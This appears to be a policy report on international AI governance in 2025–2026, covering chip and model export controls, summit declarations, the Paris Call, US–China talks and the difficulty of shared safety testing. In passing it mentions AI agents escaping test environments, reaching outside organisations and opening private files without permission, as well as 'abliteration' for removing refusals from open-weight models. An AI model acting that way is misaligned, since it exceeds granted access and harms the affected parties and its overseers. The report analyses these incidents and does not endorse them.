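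China, which objected to the declaration, had launched a rival body for AI cooperation in July, and only Kazakhstan is known to have joined both groups. Mint's *U.S. Asks Countries To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* summarises a Reuters report that the State Department has drafted a letter warning its partners that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It may be hard to make them choose sides, because China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, according to The Standard.

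### A control on a model

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was also an export control, but on models rather than chips. The Commerce Department's letter applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company believed officials were worried about a narrow way around the model's safeguards. According to the statement, this method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, but the government published no evidence against it.

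Two weeks after sending the letter, the Commerce Department allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports doubts about whether export law can regulate access to a model at all. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

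Unlike the controls on PGP, the suspension took effect within hours, because the parameters had stayed on servers Anthropic controlled. It would have been useless against an open-weight model. It may also have helped foreign competitors. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* says Chinese models' share of American firms' use of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from about 11 per cent before February to a peak of 46 per cent. Chinese models also cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the best American ones, so price may explain more of the rise than the suspension.

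### Do controls buy time or harden the rivalry?

Supporters of chip controls say the controls give safety research more time and the United States something to bargain with. Their best evidence is the trouble Chinese companies take to get American chips. Kessler told Congress in 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sold millions. He had reason to choose a low figure, but Chinese companies would be unlikely to rent chips abroad or pay smugglers if they could get enough good ones at home.

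Opponents answer that controls push China to replace American suppliers. Investors' reactions in November seemed to support both sides. The day after BIS released its rule, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent, while those of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 per cent. But controls can't be the only reason China is replacing American suppliers, since it set out to build its own chip industry years before 2022.

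The evidence that controls provoke retaliation is stronger. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month later China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts. Both governments then shelved these measures under a truce. After the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry again threatened countermeasures but also asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Diplomacy continued despite the strain. Xi met Trump as planned two days later, and China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

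The truce also suggests that controls provide bargaining power. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. The United States used its leverage to get minerals, and neither government is known to have offered looser chip controls in return for safety rules on frontier models.

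## What states have agreed on AI so far

Governments made agreements about AI while the United States and China were restricting each other's access to chips and minerals. Most of these agreements commit governments only to study, talk or publish. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty, but its parties don't have to apply it to national security.

| Agreement or body | Who takes part | Main duty | Check on compliance | Results |
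|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Advisers from over 30 countries | None for states | None | Full reports in 2025 and 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | A yearly report | None on states | First report due in July 2026 |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine founding countries and the EU | Share research and testing methods | None | Joint tests |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Developers that volunteer | Answer a questionnaire | The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them | About 20 reports in the first round |
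| Paris Declaration | Nine governments, nine companies | Build a common evaluation framework and share warnings | None specified | No published results known |
| Council of Europe convention | More than a dozen signatories, including the EU and the United States | Protect human rights and democracy when AI is in use | Members report to one another | Not in force at the end of 2025 |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Exchange views on risks and warn of incidents | None announced | Talks in September 2026 |

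### Shared assessments

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The report summarises the evidence and doesn't recommend policies. Government nominees can comment on drafts, but chair Yoshua Bengio and his team decide what goes in. At the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary line by line, which is slower but makes it harder for them to disown the findings afterwards. The United States supported the 2025 edition of the AI report but declined to support the 2026 edition.

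The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and cover only non-military AI. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

Governments can hardly agree on a limit if they disagree about what the models can do, so a shared assessment is a sensible place to start. But the evidence goes out of date quickly. The attack on Hugging Face came five months after the 2026 report judged that AI systems could not yet undermine human oversight. Bengio's team has published shorter updates between editions, which helps, but governments can still ignore findings they dislike.

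### Technical cooperation

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government AI institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the American institute had done six months earlier.

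China was not a founding member of the network. The members share research, try to make their tests comparable and have run some tests together. No member has to test a particular model or act on a bad result, and the network can't make a developer hand a model over. It's still one of the few groups in which officials from several countries work on the same technical problem, and the United States has stayed in it while rejecting most other international AI bodies.

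### Reporting

In 2023, during Japan's presidency, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, drew up 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers through what it calls the Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected reports from developers on how they follow the code. Developers fill in a seven-part questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers online.

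A reader can compare companies more easily this way than through system cards, because everyone answers the same questions. But the companies describe their own procedures, and a developer with something to hide can answer vaguely or not take part. The reports are also too slow and too general to warn anyone about a dangerous model already running.

Governments have no treaty for AI incidents comparable to the one they have for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states took only five months to negotiate a convention that obliges a government to notify others of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border.

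### The summits and the United Nations

The summits have produced broad declarations, and their membership has changed from one to the next:

- **Bletchley Park, November 2023.** Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".
- **Seoul, May 2024.** Governments promised to work on shared risk thresholds, and companies made the commitments on safety frameworks. China did not sign the ministers' statement.
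- **Paris, February 2025.** About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused.
- **New Delhi, February 2026.** Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration, including the United States and China. It dealt largely with access to AI and economic development, and its initiatives were voluntary.

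The United States and China both signed the declarations from the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, so they can agree on a shared text, but neither declaration required them to change anything. The more useful results came from arrangements made alongside the summits, such as the scientific report and the company commitments.

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside the scientific panel, and all UN members can take part. It was due to open in Geneva in July 2026 and continue in New York in 2027. The chairs summarize each meeting, so no government has to accept a text it dislikes. Poorer countries, which have little say at the G7 or in the network of institutes, can make their case there. But the Dialogue can't impose anything on the few countries that train frontier models.

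The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council on the risks of AI. The briefing created no duties, and the United States and China could each veto any resolution that did.

President Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. In the same speech he called for care with AI's "bad elements". He met Xi Jinping that day to discuss, among other things, how to manage them.

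### The Paris Declaration

President Macron of France assembled a smaller group on 9 November. About 50 people took part, many of them by video, and the French presidency published the outcome that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch government posted the same text the next day, with the names of the signatories:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
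- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies among the signatories. Her list leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds the Japanese company Sakana AI. She also reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, although his government did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either.

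The signatories made three main commitments. The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, researchers could compare test results that are now scattered across dozens of incompatible documents.

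The second commitment, on responsibility, has developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise is the most valuable in the text, because the 2026 incidents happened during testing, a phase that the EU's AI Act may not cover. But developers can't shut down other people's copies of an open-weight model. For these models, they only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which strips out a model's tendency to refuse requests.

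Under the third commitment, the signatories will share information about incidents and develop early warning systems. They only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they firmly promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The declaration published on Government.nl sets no timetable and no penalties. According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement. Stanciuc's article also notes the absence of shared risk limits. The governments could reach 2030 without publishing any test results and still not have missed a deadline. If OpenAI released a model without outside testing, it could point out that developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

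The promise of "strict compliance" with national safety standards has a similar weakness. The American federal government has set no binding standard for frontier models, so OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly promising to do what state and European law already requires of them.

CeSIA's criticism is less damaging because weak pledges can lead to stronger ones. In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and a year and a half later California required large developers to publish and follow them. Legislators could also turn the Paris promise of shutdown mechanisms into law, but nobody has to, and the two governments with the most influence over frontier developers did not sign.

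### The one AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States have signed. Signing does not bind a country until it also ratifies the convention. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It was not yet in force at the end of 2025.

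The treaty requires each member to make sure that AI is used in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This includes assessing risks, giving people a way to complain, and considering whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. Members must apply these duties to public authorities. For private companies, they can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". Negotiators added this choice after disagreeing over how far the treaty should apply to business.

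The convention has large exceptions. A member doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, though those activities must still respect international law. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all. It also doesn't cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. That condition might cover an agent that escaped from a test and shut down a hospital, but it probably wouldn't cover a laboratory quietly training a dangerous model.

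The treaty's members report on their progress within two years of joining and discuss the reports at a conference. The treaty has no inspectors or common penalties. It could help against discrimination or abusive surveillance, its drafters' main concerns, but it does very little about the catastrophic risks that people usually cite when they call for a treaty on frontier AI. The EU's AI Act does more and applies in 27 countries, but it relies on a court and a Commission that those countries had already agreed to obey.

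### Washington and Beijing before 2026

Talks between the United States and China involve fewer countries but could have more effect, because these two countries train most of the leading models. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting "a mismatch" because the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

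At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the new round of talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China.

The Lima statement was easy to make because the United States, Britain and France had already declared the same policy in 2022, neither leader is known to have wanted a machine to launch missiles, and neither side can check the other's command systems. It was useful because China's leader also made it, which would make a later change of policy more embarrassing. Asia Society notes that the Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president.

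Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI between the US and China when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without such talks while the number of incidents grew. Expectations for the new talks were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

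Bessent led the American side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the Chinese and US teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington. His role gives the subject a powerful sponsor in Washington. It also makes AI safety the responsibility of an official whose department helped draft the November chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

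### The incident channel

At the end of Xi's visit in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", and the Chinese State Council said "in November". The White House also wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the State Council wrote "AI". However, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House claimed the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

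Neither text defines an incident, and two specialists interviewed by VOA suggested different triggers. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

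If an American company's agent opened private files on a Chinese government website, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, Triolo's trigger would require a call to Beijing. Chan's would require one only if the agent did serious damage. A low threshold could produce a steady stream of embarrassing alerts, which officials might start to ignore or stop sending. A high threshold may delay the warning until after serious damage, such as a hospital losing its computers.

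Triolo adds that each government first needs a domestic system that requires its AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, only individual states have reporting rules for frontier developers, and California keeps the reports it receives confidential. American officials could therefore learn about an incident from a company's blog post and have little to tell China beyond what the post says.

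Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A phone line suits accidents better, because both sides want to prevent a misunderstanding. A government that had launched an attack would have a strong reason to call it an accident, so the other side would need its own evidence to judge that claim. Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly about any incident that affected nuclear command systems.

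The channel was apparently not yet working in November, and nobody is known to have used it. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent told an audience in the United States that the two countries "are establishing" it and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

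Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still sees some value in the talks as a way for the two sides to build confidence.

### What each side says about Shenzhen

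Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its chip rules. People have described the outcome as a human-control pledge, a military agreement or a set of guardrails, depending on whose account they read.

China's version is the most general. Xi said China and the US should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the official news agency Xinhua. Neither this statement nor China's promise of more cooperation on AI sets a rule that either country could break.

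The American version comes from spoken remarks a day later, in which Trump described the guardrails as still to come. He told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

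In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the two presidents agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then describes the agreement as covering "major military actions" and, later, a "major military operation". A rule for every military decision would affect drones that choose their own targets and missile defences that have to fire within seconds, while a rule for launching major operations would change little, because generals already make those decisions.

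If China accepted even the narrower rule, the presidents went further than Biden and Xi did in Lima, where they addressed only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account in Global Times contains no military rule. Until the two governments publish a common text, the safest reading is that both leaders favour human control and that Bessent believes they agreed on a military rule requiring it.

The phrase "minimum guardrails" has weaker support because it comes from a press summary, the headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), and not from an official text. It makes the outcome sound like a short list of rules that already exists. BigGo Finance also reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without giving a specific definition, which they would presumably need before they could limit it.

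On the same day, Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with Russia's President Putin. The three repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) does not list AI among the declaration's points. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply.

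Bessent insists that competition won't affect the military understanding. In the same interview, he argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyber attacks, is for American companies to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) and AsiaOne report that they may still have to settle tariff cuts there, along with the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

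## Why states have not agreed common safety standards

A common safety standard is a requirement that several states accept in the same terms and test in comparable ways. Outside the EU, whose members share the AI Act, no group of states is known to have one for frontier models. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU promised shared risk thresholds and compatible testing, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Two and a half years later, they are not known to have published any shared thresholds.

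### Different ideas of the danger

The United States and Britain had nearly opposite reasons for refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025. Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan* reports that US Vice President JD Vance attacked "overly precautionary" regulation, while British officials complained that the text did too little on "harder questions around national security". Tougher wording on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would have done little to satisfy Vance.

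The American government regards losing its lead in AI as a serious danger in itself. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that international bodies have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for surveillance. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). But that week he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, CNA reports.

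China talks more about sharing access to AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives WAICO's aim as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" but mentions no safety test or limit on models. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also called for AI to stay under human control and objected to defining national security too broadly, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

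No Western country joined WAICO. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private meeting at which AI policy specialists called the organisation "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The specialists also thought it had few African members, although ten of its 29 founders are African.

The EU wants shared evidence and rules, but it worries about falling behind. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July, its representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. On 1 December EU ministers called for more cooperation on AI safety. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report, names only Hungary's technology minister as asking the EU to start an international agreement. France's minister wanted Europe to help shape safety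 frameworks, while Germany's said it had to catch up with the leading developers. EU leaders had already put off their next AI discussion until 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

India's AI guidelines of November 2025 include "innovation over restraint" as a principle and rely mostly on existing laws. India, like Britain, has nevertheless signed both the Seoul promise on risk thresholds and the American-led San Francisco Declaration on supply chains. None of these positions includes slowing the development of frontier models.

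States can still accept the same rule for different reasons. A government that fears espionage and one that fears losing control of AI can both want developers to keep AI agents inside their test environments. Such agreement is possible on precautions that are easy to adopt and also serve other purposes, but not on a slowdown, because a government that thinks the danger is remote has no reason to accept the sacrifice.

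### Agreeing on one cyber test

Even if several governments agreed that a developer must test whether a new model can break into well-defended networks, and add protections before release if it can, they would still have to agree on what the test is.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members of the international network of government AI institutes tested AI agents together in July 2025. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber part on two open-weight models. They wanted to learn about testing methods rather than rank the models.

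The governments would first have to choose the tasks. The institutes used two sets of hacking puzzles in which a model must find a hidden piece of text. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and InterCode has 79 easier ones. The choice of puzzle set affected the results more than anything else the institutes varied. Model F succeeded in over half of its InterCode attempts within 125,000 tokens, while both models barely reached 5 per cent on Cybench within 150,000. A government that wanted a lenient test could therefore argue for the harder puzzles, which make models appear less capable.

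Some puzzles were also faulty. One gave the wrong file name, which caused four of Model F's or Model E's ten attempts at it to fail. The institutes found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of Model E's failed InterCode attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

Next, the governments would have to decide how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities. The institutes gave each model ten attempts per puzzle, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the same "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. The conditions still differed, because Model F had extra limits on its choice of words and Model E did not. Raising the temperature hurt the performance of only one of the two models, which Seah and colleagues identify as Model E in their detailed results but as Model F in their summary.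 Doubling the token budget made almost no difference, though they warn that a more capable model might make better use of the extra tokens.

The pass mark is just as open to dispute. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of solving each puzzle on any independent attempt. Its average score is 10 per cent, but its chance of solving each puzzle at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If governments set the limit at 50 per cent, the model is safe by the first measure and dangerous by the second. The second measure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying. The choice of measure matters in practice, because Model F solved 57 per cent of the InterCode puzzles on some attempts but not on others.

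Small tests are also imprecise. If a model attempts each of 40 puzzles once and solves 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 35 to 65 per cent, so two honest laboratories could easily put the same model on opposite sides of the limit.

A model can look safe because it is incompetent. In another part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private data, one model did 8 percentage points better on the privacy tasks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian analysts concluded that it was often worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi, and they expect such models to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

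Finally, governments would have to decide who sees the tasks and results. If they publish the tasks, developers can train models to do well on them. If they keep the tasks secret, as the United States does with the NSA's cyber tests, other states have to take the results on trust. In February 2026, the institutes agreed on principles such as reproducibility but were still discussing what information to share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). China, which is not a member of their network, has its own initiative. In July, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources.

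Testing methods are improving. The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026 (UK AISI, 2026). The guidance covers tests that software can repeat and score without human judgement (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). But the network took 20 months from its launch to complete it, and its members still had open questions about how to test agents, the systems that caused the incidents of 2026.

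Governments may not need a precise test to identify the most dangerous models. The gap between newer and older OpenAI models in AISI's simulated company network was so large that it would probably remain even if states used quite different temperature settings and token budgets. A common test could therefore start with extreme cases and leave each state to judge the close ones.

### Slow standards bodies

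Governments often leave technical details to standards bodies. The two main international ones, ISO and IEC, have a joint AI committee whose members are national standards organisations, including those of the United States and China. It makes a standard in roughly four steps:

1. A member proposes a standard, and the committee votes on whether to start work. Enough members must also agree to send experts.
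2. The experts write drafts, and the committee comments on them until it reaches consensus.
3. National members vote on the draft for 12 weeks. It passes if two thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. The committee corrects the text, sometimes holds another vote, and ISO and IEC publish it.

ISO normally takes 18 months to three years to develop a standard, and the vote in step 3 takes 12 weeks. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after first warning about its cyber skills.

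In Europe, the equivalent bodies are CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission asks them for standards to support a law, their joint committee drafts the text, and national bodies comment and vote. If the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025, but the committee approved its first only in summer 2026. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise counted the approval as one of the season's "wins". The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months, partly because the standards weren't ready.

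The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It requires an organisation to manage AI by having a written policy, naming the people responsible, assessing risks and effects on society, auditing itself and correcting its failures. An independent certifier checks whether the organisation does these things. Certification doesn't measure how dangerous any model is, and the standard sets no limit on models' capabilities. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and in 2026 its models still reached three outside organisations during tests. The certifier may still have been right, since a company can have a sound management process and misconfigure a test.

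Independent experts drafted the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice in under a year, largely because they did not need a vote of national standards bodies. They could skip that vote because the EU already had a law and a regulator to back the rules. Experts could write an equally good text for the United States and China just as quickly, but neither country would have agreed to follow it.

### Open-weight models

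Even with a finished standard, open-weight models would be a problem because they trail closed ones by so little. AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, and in October 2025 Epoch AI estimated it at about three months on an index of general ability. These estimates cover different skills. Developers also sometimes tune models to do well on public tests, so the gap in real work may be larger.

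Suppose ten countries require strong safeguards on a closed model that is good at hacking. Six months later, a developer in an eleventh country publishes the weights of a model with similar capabilities, and criminals in all ten countries can download it. To prevent this, the standard has to bind that developer before release, so it needs the agreement of the countries where open-weight developers work, above all China.

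China has reasons to refuse limits on releasing open models. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise said China had helped other countries build AI capacity more by releasing these models than through diplomacy. Companies abroad also use Chinese models where American ones are expensive or unavailable. A limit on releases would reduce China's influence and deprive poorer countries of models they can run themselves.

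Engineers may be able to make some releases safer. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and AISI filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for small models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, though they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Removing hacking skills would be harder because they overlap heavily with ordinary programming. Commercial pressure may also help a little, since some Chinese companies have started to release their models in stages.

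### Domestic politics

The United States has trouble offering other countries a safety standard because it has not settled whether the federal government or individual states should write one at home. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to one. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. State laws are the closest thing the country has to a national safety standard, since those of California, New York and Illinois contain the main binding safety duties on American frontier developers. However, individual states can't sign treaties.

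Companies try to influence these disputes. In 2025 investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI rules. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The Senate vote suggests that money does not always decide the result.

Lobbying has also disrupted an international negotiation. In November 2023, after the French developer Mistral had lobbied against strict rules, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for general-purpose AI models in the EU's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. Talks on the Act temporarily stalled. The final law kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models with systemic risk.

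Changes of government make promises less reliable. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that this left Trump less room to deliver what he had promised China. She added that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to" because the Treasury and the Commerce Department are fighting over chip exports. A formal treaty would also need the support of two thirds of the Senate. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, three years after President Clinton signed it.

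Governments can avoid some of these obstacles by passing similar domestic laws instead of ratifying a treaty. California and New York have coordinated their definitions of AI incidents this way, according to Tanner and colleagues. But a new government can repeal its law without breaking any promise to the others.

### States without frontier developers

Most countries have little influence over how developers build frontier models. A UN scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China had about 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the rest.

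Many of these countries put access to AI first. The UN received over 1,500 written submissions before the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Governments were the only group to give priority to capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions), while most other groups put safety first. The New Delhi summit five months earlier had also dealt largely with access. A forum that includes everyone may therefore spend much of its time on subjects other than frontier safety.

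Joining a technical body does not necessarily give a country much control over its tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the AI institutes' three published joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks in the July 2025 exercise but has no documented role in running any model. The software that scored the answers was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Canada has no documented role in running models either, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. The records do not show whether either country wanted to do more.

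Few countries train frontier models, so a small group of powerful states could write a standard without the rest. But developers could then move to countries outside the agreement, which would be asked to enforce rules they had no part in writing. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

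Governments could instead offer access in exchange for safety commitments, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology in exchange for inspections. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Seoul promise on risk thresholds, so a government can want access and still support safety rules. Xi's offer of about 1,000 training places a year for the whole developing world is a modest version of this, but he has not publicly asked for safety commitments in return.

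### What technical work could remove

These obstacles differ in how much engineers and scientists could do about them. From most to least, a reasonable ranking is:

1. **Immature testing.** Better tasks, repeated trials and agreed settings would remove most of the problem, though governments would still have to choose how much risk to accept.
2. **Slow standards bodies.** Researchers could hand committees a tested draft and save months of work. They can't shorten the national votes much.
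3. **Open-weight models.** Safeguards that survive retraining would make an agreement on releases far easier, at least for biological risks. They would come too late for the models that developers have already published.
4. **Unequal influence.** Shared computing and remote access would let more countries run tests themselves. The countries that own the computers could still withdraw it.
5. **Disagreement about the danger.** Good evidence can change minds about what models are able to do. It can't tell a government how much growth or military advantage to give up for a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe.
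6. **Domestic politics.** A perfect test would give legislators one less excuse for delay, but it would not settle who should regulate AI or stop the next government from changing course.

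## How an agreement on AI could be verified

If several governments agreed on a standard, for example that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP before passing a common safety test, each would want evidence that the others were obeying it. No state is known to have let foreign inspectors check its AI chips, so most knowledge about verifying AI agreements comes from designs, laboratory experiments and a few pilots.

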